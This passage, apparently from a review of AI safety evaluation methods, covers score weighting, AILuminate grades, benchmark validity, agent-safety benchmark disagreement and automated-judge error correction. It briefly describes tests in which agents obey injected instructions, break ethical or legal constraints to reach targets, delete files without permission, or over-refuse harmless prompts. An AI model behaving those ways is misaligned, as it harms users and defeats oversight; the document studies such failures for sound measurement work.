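| Healthcare | Claude Haiku 4.5 (81.6) | GPT-5 mini (81.2) | 3 |
| Code assistant | GPT-5 mini (82.2) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (79.8) | 14 |
| Customer chatbot | Gemini 3 Flash (83.5) | GPT-5 mini (82.1) | 5 |
| Content moderation | GPT-5 mini (86.0) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (85.4) | 12 |
| Research | GPT-4o (80.3) | Gemini 3 Flash (78.2) | 1 |

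Four models take first place under at least one set of weights. GPT-4o moves from 1st to 14th because it has the highest privacy score (91.1) but resists jailbreaks poorly (51.4). Some of the other changes are small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.4-point win on healthcare, which slightly different weights could erase. The leaderboard lists the winners as GPT-5, Claude-4.5 and Gemini 3, and readers learn only from an appendix that these are the smaller, cheaper versions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is more useful for studying how weights affect rankings than for choosing a model.

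Deniz and colleagues compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Among the top 15 models, the average τ between rankings from two sets of weights was 0.455, so about 27% of pairs changed order.

The six sets of weights might have been unusual, so Deniz and colleagues also drew 10,000 sets at random, with every combination of nine non-negative weights adding up to 1 equally likely. Across all the models, the resulting rankings had an average τ of 0.775 with the equal-weight ranking, which means about 11% of pairs were reversed. The broad order is therefore fairly stable, partly because the full list includes many weak models that lose under almost any weights. First place is less stable, because although one of the four leading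 models held it in 82% of the draws, eight different models held it at least once. Someone who chose the weights after seeing the results could have made any of those eight the winner, which is a good reason to fix the weights in advance.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 mini scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash in all nine groups, so no set of weights can put Gemini ahead. GPT-5 mini also scored higher than Grok 4 Fast overall, by 81.8 to 76.0, but Grok scored slightly higher in three groups, and a user who cared only about those groups would prefer Grok.

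### Keeping the intermediate values visible

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NIST, proposes publishing every intermediate value along with the overall score. Its "measurement tree" has the raw data at the bottom. Each node above the data represents a concept and summarises the values directly beneath it by a stated rule, such as the mean or the maximum. The top node is the overall score.

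Suppose one node covers the values 1 and 3, and another covers 2 and 2. If every node takes the mean, both nodes equal 2 and so does the overall score. If every node takes the maximum, the two nodes equal 3 and 2, and the overall score is 3. With the full tree, a reader can see which rule the evaluator used and how much it affected the score.

In a pilot, Greenberg and colleagues scored three AI applications from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk to validity and reliability. A travel planner scored 2.88, a television summariser that was supposed to avoid spoilers scored 4.29, and a meal planner scored 6.30. Each overall score was the highest of the scores from three kinds of testing. For the meal planner, scripted tests gave 6.30, attempts by people to make it fail gave 3.39, and trials with ordinary users gave 2.80. Averaging these would have given 4.16. The scripted tests also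 used small samples, so the meal planner's overall score came from the weakest evidence of the three. A reader who saw only the overall score could not have known this.

Greenberg and colleagues advise against using the pilot to rank the models, because it didn't account for measurement uncertainty and the applications did different tasks. Even with better data, their method for ordering trees would leave many pairs unranked, because one tree counts as lower than another only if it is at least as low at every node. GPT-5 mini meets the same condition against Gemini 2.0 Flash but not against Grok 4 Fast. Evaluators still have to make choices when they use a tree, but the tree makes those choices easier to criticise.

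### Grading against a reference system

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades each system by comparison with others. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how it tests chatbots with single prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and hate. Let S be the percentage of a system's responses that violate the benchmark's standard, and S* the ratio of S to the same percentage for a reference system. The grades are then:

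| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* is at most 0.5 |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more |

The reference is a composite of the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, which have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It uses the worse of their two scores, so at least two accessible systems are always rated Good or better.

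If the reference has 4% violations, a system with 5% has a ratio of 1.25 and earns a Good. If small open models later improve and the reference falls to 2%, the same system's ratio becomes 2.5 and its grade drops to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues intend expectations to rise like this. The grade shows a buyer how a system compares with readily available alternatives, not whether it is safe enough for a particular use. If every available system were dangerous, some would still be Good. The bands are also wide enough that, with a reference of 4%, violation rates of 2.1% and 5.9% both earn a Good, while 6.1% earns a Fair.

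Each hazard has its own reference score, so a grade of Good can represent different violation rates for privacy and hate. The hazard grades also assume that a harmful response belongs to the same category as its prompt, but a prompt about defamation can produce advice on committing a crime. An automated evaluator overcounts violations. It does so for both the tested system and the reference, so comparing them cancels part of the error, but the remaining uncertainty can span more than one grade.

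In June 2026, MLCommons still listed the safety benchmark as version 1.0, with the same five grades. A companion jailbreak benchmark was at draft version 0.5. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system had received an Excellent grade on either benchmark.

### One rating or a profile

Ghosh and colleagues created the overall grade for people without technical training who have to decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. Those are yes-or-no decisions, so they require weighing one risk against another. If the evaluator publishes only a long list of separate scores, buyers will weigh the risks informally, and sellers can advertise whichever score makes them look best. A formula fixed in advance applies equally to every company and is open to criticism, which makes it attractive to regulators.

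The main objection is that a general formula can't reflect every user's priorities. A hospital and a software company should sometimes choose different models, as the results under different weights illustrate. People can also easily repeat a single grade without its definition. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes a separate Alignment Index, which combines four other dimensions into its own overall grade, so "EuroSafeAI gave it a B" could refer to either index. MLCommons tries to prevent such confusion by requiring anyone who quotes an overall grade to name the system, language, benchmark and version, and the date they retrieved the grade.

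A buyer can also choose from a profile without reducing it to a single number, by setting a minimum score for each risk. Suppose the minimum is 60 in all nine of Deniz and colleagues' groups. The six models with the highest equal-weight scores all qualify. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in seventh and eighth place, fail on jailbreaks, while Grok 4 Fast, in twelfth, qualifies. The buyer can then rank the qualifying models using weights that suit the intended use. The minimum is itself a value judgement, and a small change in it can change which models qualify. Raising it from 60 to 62 would exclude Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, each by half a point or less.

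## Whether a test measures the risk it is named for

A buyer who sets a minimum score for privacy trusts that the privacy test measures privacy. Benchmark developers choose the names of their tests, and a test can measure something narrower than its name suggests, or something else altogether. Evidence about what a test measures can come from its prompts, from how its scores relate to other scores, and from what happens once models are in use.

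### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers justify their language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both a benchmark and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to discard those that clearly didn't qualify. A team of 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. An expert then answered 21 questions about each article, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its authors made.

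Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the articles gave a widely agreed definition. "Harmlessness" is one of the contested terms. A benchmark can reasonably use one meaning of it, but a reader who has another in mind will misunderstand the score.

Sampling was often weak as well. For their test cases, 12.3% of the articles used only data that was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% used some. Only 17.1% drew any cases at random from a defined set. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers. A safety test has the same problem if its hate-speech prompts all come from one English-language forum.

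About half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena. As noted earlier, only 16% used statistical tests.

These percentages mostly describe tests of capability, because alignment benchmarks made up only 8.1% of the sample, or about 36 articles. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. A second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, and the average agreement was 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some counts depend on the reviewer.

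Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark authors:

- Define the phenomenon, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
- Measure nothing else. A test that demands answers in a strict format, for example, also measures skill at formatting.
- Choose test cases that represent the whole range of the task.
- When reusing a dataset, explain its limitations and compare the new results with the original ones.
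- Check whether models have trained on the test cases, and keep some cases private.
- Report uncertainty, and use statistical methods to compare models.
- Study the errors to find out whether they are failures of the intended kind.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the phenomenon.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. GSM8K's creators also describe it as a probe of informal reasoning, but that claim is harder to support because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Safety tests can likewise have names that are broader than what they measure. A test of whether a model refuses written requests for malware is good evidence of how it responds to such requests, but much weaker evidence of its "cyber safety".

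### Harmful prompts that are not harmful

The simplest check of content validity is to read the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues did this for the survey of 17 attack methods described earlier. The 160 prompts written for that survey, ten in each of 16 categories, were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies.

Even without any attack, models complied with many of the prompts. The success rate of the unmodified prompts ranged from 31% for a Llama 2 model to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and in some categories, such as adult content, it reached 80% to 94%. Either the models were very unsafe or the prompts were not very harmful. The adult-content prompts included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that answering these would not violate any reasonable reading of the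 policies.

They checked each of the ten prompts on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. It prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials targeted at specific demographics. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly permitted for two.

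The clear violation was a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Many of the other prompts began with "Can you", so a model could reasonably answer them as questions about its abilities. When a prompt asked whether it could help produce many posts for a political campaign, Llama 3 replied with a request for more information. Other prompts contained requests for campaign materials but didn't specify that the campaign was political. Another reader might classify several of the borderline cases differently, depending on whether they count vague advice as "facilitating" a prohibited activity.

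The survey reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. But a model that refused the one clearly prohibited request and answered the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90%.

Harmless prompts can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose only 60 of a test's 100 prompts are truly harmful. Model A complies with 10% of the harmful prompts and 40% of the harmless ones, while model B complies with 5% of the harmful prompts and 95% of the harmless ones. A's measured failure rate is 22% and B's is 41%, although B complies with half as many harmful prompts, because the test penalises B for answering harmless ones. Removing the harmless prompts, or scoring them separately as a test of excessive refusal, would correct the ranking.

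A test can also lack content validity because of what it leaves out. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. Seven of the 40 focus on an agent's memory, mostly on attacks that plant false or malicious content in it. None of them tests for a more ordinary failure, in which the agent's software summarises a conversation that has become too long and drops an instruction such as "confirm before acting". An agent could score perfectly on every memory benchmark and still delete files without permission after losing that instruction.

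### Four agent-safety tests with different rankings

If two tests measure the same risk, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks:

- AgentHarm asks the agent directly to carry out harmful tasks (50 cases).
- AgentDojo tests prompt injection (250 cases across five simulated work environments).
- InjecAgent also tests prompt injection, using a different set of tools and attacks (50 cases).
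- ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to achieve a target (40 scenarios, each in two versions).

The table shows the percentage of unsafe results for half of the models. Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm result because the provider's rate limits prevented the test from finishing.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
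| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 has the worst result on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best result on ODCV-Bench but ties for the worst on AgentDojo.

Li and colleagues measured the overall agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it, one ranks n models on each of m tests and adds up the ranks of each model i to get a total Rᵢ. If the tests agree, some models will have very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the totals will be similar. Without ties,

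W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)],

where R̄ is the average total. W is 1 if every test gives the same ranking and 0 if every model has the same total. Chance alone produces some spread in the totals, so unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/m, or 0.25 for four tests.

For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 (p = 0.94), which means four unrelated rankings would agree at least this much 94% of the time. W would have to exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level. Calculating W from the published percentages gives about 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. Both values are below the average for unrelated rankings.

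One interpretation is that the tests measure different risks. Refusing a criminal's request requires the agent to recognise that the user's goal is harmful. Resisting a prompt injection requires it to ignore instructions that don't come from the user, and ODCV-Bench has no attacker. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Low agreement would then not be a flaw in any of the tests, but it would be a reason not to call any one of them a measure of "agent safety".

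The other interpretation is that the tests are poor. The best evidence for this comes from the two prompt-injection benchmarks, which are supposed to measure the same risk. Three models failed every AgentDojo case and no InjecAgent case, so at least one of the tests must be a bad guide to prompt injection in general. It is most likely InjecAgent, which hardly ranks the models because ten of the 11 failed no cases and the eleventh, Grok, failed only one.

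AgentHarm also says little about most of the models. Apart from Grok, they failed between 2 and 10 of its 50 cases, and many of those differences could be chance. Noise of this kind weakens any correlation between tests. In the standard formula from psychology,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Two tests of exactly the same risk, each with a reliability of 0.5, would have a correlation of only about 0.5.

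The AgentDojo results may have a more basic problem, a scoring error. Surprisingly, three leading models failed all 250 cases, while the small open model GPT-OSS-20B failed 55%. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would have reversed the ranking. They suggest instead that highly capable agents follow every instruction, including the injected ones, and they point out that the ranking was similar in four of the five environments. But a scoring error could also produce similar rankings across environments.

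Reversing the AgentDojo column raises the tie-corrected W from 0.19 to 0.56, which would be significant (p ≈ 0.01), and makes Grok the least safe of the 11 models on all four tests. The published percentages aren't enough to tell whether the column was reported in the wrong direction, but someone could find out by checking the logs of individual cases. Until then, the low W is weak evidence that these risks are unrelated, and Grok's first place on AgentDojo is doubtful.

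### Whether safety scores track general capability

Discriminant validity requires that a safety test not simply measure how capable a model is. To check this, researchers combine several capability scores into one index and correlate it with the safety scores across many models. Ren and colleagues (2024) found strong correlations for many safety benchmarks. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

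If a capability index predicts a safety test's scores almost perfectly, the test adds little information. A developer who made a model larger couldn't cite its higher safety score as evidence that its safety training had improved. But the correlation doesn't prove that the test is invalid, because a more capable model may actually be safer. For example, a model that reads more carefully may be better at spotting a disguised request for malware.

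*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a study by Burnell and colleagues of 29 models released between 2021 and 2023. They used factor analysis, which groups tests whose scores rise and fall together. BBQ, the social bias test discussed earlier, was grouped with two mathematics benchmarks. This makes sense because many BBQ questions test whether the model notices that a passage doesn't contain the answer, which takes comprehension as well as fairness. However, the sample was small and the statistical model fitted the data poorly.

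Kearns's own analysis covers 4,395 models on 19 tests of capability, such as logical deduction and understanding sports. None is a safety test, but the results show how much correlation to expect between any two tests. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.64. Larger models tend to do better on everything, so Kearns also estimated the effect of model size on each score and removed it, which lowered the average to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but models of the same size still tend to do well or badly on many tests at once.

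A correlation of 0.5 between a safety test and a capability test would therefore be unremarkable. It also means that agreement between two safety tests can be misleading. Suppose two hate-speech tests have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with capability. The partial correlation, which removes the part that capability explains, is

(0.64 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.15 / 0.51 ≈ 0.29.

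Most of the apparent agreement about hate speech came from capability.

Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several underlying capabilities, and each test score reflects those capabilities plus measurement error. This statistical model did better than a standard factor model that ignores size on a measure that balances fit against complexity, but slightly worse on other measures. The same approach could separate a tendency to behave safely from size and skill if researchers had safety scores for enough AI models.

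The choice of models affects the result of any such study. Public leaderboards contain many nearly identical models, and companies may release only the models that did well in private tests. An earlier study that Kearns describes began with 3,862 models from the same leaderboard and kept only 591, partly to remove redundant ones. A sample ranging from tiny to huge models will also tend to show a stronger correlation with capability than a sample of six leading models, which may be the only ones a buyer is considering.

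For agents, the correlation can be reversed, so that weaker models look safer. An agent that falls for a prompt injection may still fail to carry out the attack because it can't use the tools properly. Li and colleagues cite WASP, a benchmark for web agents, for the term "security by incompetence". Suppose model A follows 50% of injected instructions but completes only 20% of the attacks it starts, while model B follows 20% and completes 90%. The attack succeeds 10% of the time against A and 18% against B. A looks safer, but if a better version used tools perfectly and was just as easy to trick, the attack could succeed 50% of the time.

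Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 agent benchmarks measure only safety, so their results can't show whether an agent scored as safe only because it lacked the ability to do harm. They recommend comparing models that do equally well on harmless tasks, and reporting how safety scores correlate with capability. In prompt-injection tests, an evaluator can also record separately whether an agent tried to follow the injected instruction and whether it succeeded.

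### From test scores to expected harm

People who use a cyber safety test usually care about cyberattacks, so the most convincing evidence of validity would be that the scores predict real harm. Evaluators could collect this evidence for common harms. For example, they could test ten deployed agents for prompt injection, count each agent's incidents per million sessions, and check whether agents with worse scores had more incidents. According to Li and colleagues, nobody has validated the agent benchmarks against real incident data.

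A related check is to have human reviewers judge whether the failures found by a test are realistic. ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate an agent's tools, and reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it identified to be real-world risks. This percentage does not measure how often those failures happen.

For rarer and more serious harms, researchers build risk models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method in six steps:

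1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage per successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that could reveal how much a model would help.
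5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of total harm.

The table gives an invented example for a cyberattack with three stages.

| Quantity | Without AI | With a model that scores 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
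| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $225 million |

The model adds $125 million a year in expected damage. The benchmark score affects this figure only through the experts' judgement that a model with this score would raise the number of attempts and the chance of passing the second stage. If that judgement is wrong, the figure will be wrong even if the benchmark measures hacking skill perfectly.

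Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity. A computer draws a value from each range, combines them, and repeats this many times to show how much the total could vary. If each of the four quantities in the table could be twice or half the best guess, the estimated total could be up to 16 times too high or too low. The chance of success at each stage also has to be conditional on getting through the earlier stages. An attacker who gets through the first stage is probably more skilled than average, so multiplying the average success rates for each stage could understate the risk.

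Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm caused by AI with which to check such models. Cyberattacks happen often enough to provide a rough test. If a risk model predicted that damage would rise tenfold and the yearly totals barely changed, its builders would have a reason to revise it. Catastrophes provide almost no such evidence. Suppose one model puts the annual chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 1% and another at 0.01%. A decade without such a pandemic would hardly favour either model, because the chance of that is 90% under the first and 99.9% under the second.

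Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. But ten years without an attack is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual chance as high as 26%. The record also comes largely from a time when models were much weaker. And if a bad test result leads a developer to add safeguards, these may prevent the harm that the test predicted, which would make the result look like a false alarm.

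Researchers therefore use substitutes for outcomes. Murray and colleagues use structured expert judgement, in which experts give several rounds of estimates under a protocol already used in other fields. This makes the assumptions explicit and shows where experts disagree. But few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and experts who agree may share the same mistake. A good record on ordinary forecasts also does not guarantee good estimates of events that have never happened.

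Murray and colleagues are also exploring the use of language models as estimators, after checking the models' answers against those of human experts. This would make it easy to update a risk model for each new release. But the check shows only that the models agree with the experts, so it would not detect the experts' errors. Using a language model to estimate how dangerous language models are is also awkwardly circular.

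Another substitute is to test individual links in the chain, such as by replacing an expert's guess about one laboratory stage with the result of a randomised uplift trial. Righetti and Halstead, whose work Murray and colleagues describe, estimate how much a given trial result would raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. Even if the trial is rigorous, the step from laboratory success to an epidemic still rests on judgement, because a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid detection and release the pathogen.

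## Errors made by automated judges and auditors

A risk model takes benchmark scores as input, and on most tests with open answers, those scores come from a language model judge that decides which responses are failures. The judge makes mistakes, and may make more of them on one model's responses than on another's. In conversational tests, the result also depends on the skill of the auditor that plays the user.

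### How a judge's errors change a measured rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Both depend on what counts as a real failure, so an evaluator who has not defined failure can't know either. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues advise caution with published figures on judges' accuracy.

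Let α be a model's true failure rate. A share α of its responses are failures, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The other 1 − α are acceptable, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. On average, then,

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula in an example with two models that both fail half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each model, but the measured failure rates are 0.46 and 0.60. For each model, only one pair of judge error rates fits these figures.

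| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured failure rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Models A and B each fail on 500 of 1,000 responses. The judge catches 380 of A's failures and wrongly flags 80 of its acceptable responses, so A's measured failure rate is 46%. It catches 450 of B's failures and wrongly flags 150 acceptable responses, so B's measured rate is 60%. The judge makes 200 mistakes on each model, but most are missed failures for A and false alarms for B. Testing more cases would make the evaluator more confident in the false 14-point gap between the models.

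The same error rates can reverse a real difference. If A truly fails 55% of the time and B 45%, their measured failure rates are 49% and 57%, so B looks less safe than A when it is actually safer. A's true failure rate would have to be at least 23 percentage points higher than B's before A measured as less safe.

A judge with the same TPR and FPR on both models does less damage. The FPR adds the same amount to each score and disappears when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

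measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference.

With a judge whose true positive rate (TPR) is 0.76 and false positive rate (FPR) is 0.16, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6. The order is still right as long as the TPR exceeds the FPR.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 5% of acceptable responses. The measured rate is 5.9%, and about 85% of the flagged responses are acceptable. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only to 5.4%.

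### Correcting the rate with human labels

Solving the formula for α gives a correction:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For model A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for model B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. Epidemiologists have used the same correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen proposed it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to failure rates.

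To use it, an evaluator needs people to label some of the responses that the judge has scored. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) defines the estimated TPR as the share of human-labelled failures that the judge flagged, and the estimated FPR as the share of human-labelled acceptable responses that the judge flagged. Both groups have to be large enough. If a model fails 2% of the time, 200 randomly chosen responses will contain about four failures, which is far too few to estimate a TPR.

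The estimated error rates are uncertain too, which adds uncertainty to the corrected figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty and a way to allocate human labels that narrows the interval.

A failure rate corrected for a judge's errors can remain very uncertain if those errors were measured on few labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a judge to decide whether items from two different reviews were similar. On labelled examples, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs, a TPR of 87.1%, and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 other pairs, an FPR of 3.2%. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a true FPR anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If a safety judge had the same record and flagged 5% of a model's responses, the corrected failure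 rate would be about 2%, but the uncertainty in the FPR alone would allow anything from zero to about 5%.

When the measured rate is below the estimated false positive rate, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which the study replaces with zero. A corrected rate of zero doesn't mean there were no failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined agents that carry out transactions for customers, a judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction can't recover any of them because it has no flagged responses to scale up. Finding such defects requires someone to read a sample of the conversations the judge passed.

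The paper also warns against using a TPR measured on different units. Its judge recognised about one in five defect patterns, but the correction requires the share of defective turns that the judge detects. A judge that missed most kinds of defect could still detect most defective turns if it recognised the most common kind.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index. The index is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable responses equally often. A small index magnifies any error in the numerator. If chance moves the measured rate by 3 percentage points, the corrected rate moves by 5 points when the index is 0.6 and by 30 when it is 0.1.

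Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when an evaluator saves money by labelling one model's responses and applying the judge's error rates on that model to another. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, using A's error rates for B gives B a corrected rate of (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73, which widens the false gap between the models from 14 points to 23.

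Fiedler found a real case of this in a test of correctness, not safety. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows each judge's index.

| Subject | Judge | On Gemma 3's answers | On Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
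| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's answers barely better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Sharing one set of labels gave a biology comparison in the wrong direction, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. In Fiedler's simulations, too, sharing labels could distort a comparison more than leaving the judge's scores uncorrected.

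Fiedler recommends reporting each model's index, and the difference between them, before relying on a corrected comparison. This requires some labels for every model, which removes much of the saving.

If people have labeled responses from every model, an evaluator can also use a steadier method, prediction-powered inference. It takes the failure rate that people found in a random sample and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's rates on the full test and on that sample. Suppose people find failures in 30% of a sample of 200 responses, while the judge flags 35% of that sample and 38% of the full test. The judge's rate is 3 points higher on the full test, which suggests that the sample was slightly too easy, so the simplest version of the method estimates a failure rate of 33%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the adjustment less weight when the judge is unreliable. In Fiedler's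 simulations, PPI++ stayed close to its nominal accuracy even with poor judges.

### Why a judge errs more on some models than on others

Several differences in how models write affect automated judges, and Chouldechova and colleagues collect examples from earlier research. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual style of safe response as harmful, but rarely made this error on other models. Mazeika and colleagues found that measured attack success fell as models wrote longer responses. This may be because judges make different errors on long texts, but it could also have other causes.

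Judge errors can depend on the attack method as well as the model. Some attacks append nonsense strings to a request, which can cause a model to give an irrelevant or invented answer. Mei and colleagues found that common judges count some of these answers as successful attacks, so an attack could get a high success rate by producing such answers rather than harmful instructions. In the study that compared 392 responses with one, the judge flagged responses that contained only a special marker, and the researchers had to filter them out.

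Automated judges also apply different standards of harm. Kim and colleagues used two judges for their Korean benchmark, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B, and published examples where the two disagreed. GPT-5 nano flagged a list of techniques for manipulating public opinion, which Qwen passed as educational. Qwen flagged a comment mocking protesting delivery workers, which GPT-5 nano passed because it contained no instructions. If these examples are typical, a model that tends to fail by insulting people will look safer under GPT-5 nano, and one that tends to give away dangerous methods will look safer under Qwen.

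The language of a judge's instructions can change its verdict. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen, acting as the judge, flagged a response about altering photographs under English instructions but passed it under Korean ones. Human checks suggested that the verdicts under Korean instructions were too simple, so the team used English, while acknowledging that the judge misses some nuances of Korean prompts.

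Judges may also favour responses from their own model family, as Wataoka and colleagues have documented. Three of the 12 models that Kim and colleagues tested came from the same family as one of the judges. Rescoring those three with only the unrelated judge moved each by at most two places in the ranking.

A second set of their results is less reassuring about whether the Qwen judge favours Qwen models. For a comparison with Japanese prompts, they rescored seven models on the Korea-specific set using only the Qwen judge. Failure rates fell by slightly more than half for the two Qwen models, from 23.3% to 11.4% and from 28.4% to 13.2%, but by only 27% to 43% for the other five. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but so would Qwen models tending to fail in ways that the Qwen judge overlooks in any model. Refusal rates also differ slightly between the two sets of results, so the two sets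 may not cover exactly the same responses.

### Rankings that survive a change of judge

Rankings do not necessarily depend on the judge. Kim and colleagues count a response as harmful if either of their judges flags it, and they tested how much this rule matters. The table shows the average attack success rate over the 12 models under four rules.

| Response counts as harmful if | Korea-specific prompts | General prompts |
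|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano flags it | 21.4% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-235B flags it | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| Either flags it | 30.9% | 37.9% |
| Both flag it | 13.8% | 19.2% |

The rates roughly double from the strictest rule for defining harm to the loosest, but the same models are the safest and the least safe on each set under all four rules. On the Korea-specific set, each alternative ranking has a correlation of 0.92 to 0.95 with the main ranking. Kim and colleagues conclude that the rule affects the scale of the rates but not the order of the models.

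That conclusion is too strong for the general set, where the ranking from Qwen alone has a correlation of only 0.69 with the main ranking. Kendall's τ is 0.52, which means that 16 of the 66 pairs (about 24%) changed order. Even these figures overstate the support for the main ranking, because every response that Qwen flags also counts as harmful under the main rule.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports closer agreement on a benchmark for models that both read and produce text and images. Three people and three language models rated outputs from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (high risk). The table averages their ratings over the six tasks that all three target systems could perform.

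| Rated by | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 1.59 | 1.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 1.31 | 1.74 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.77 | 1.66 | 2.01 |
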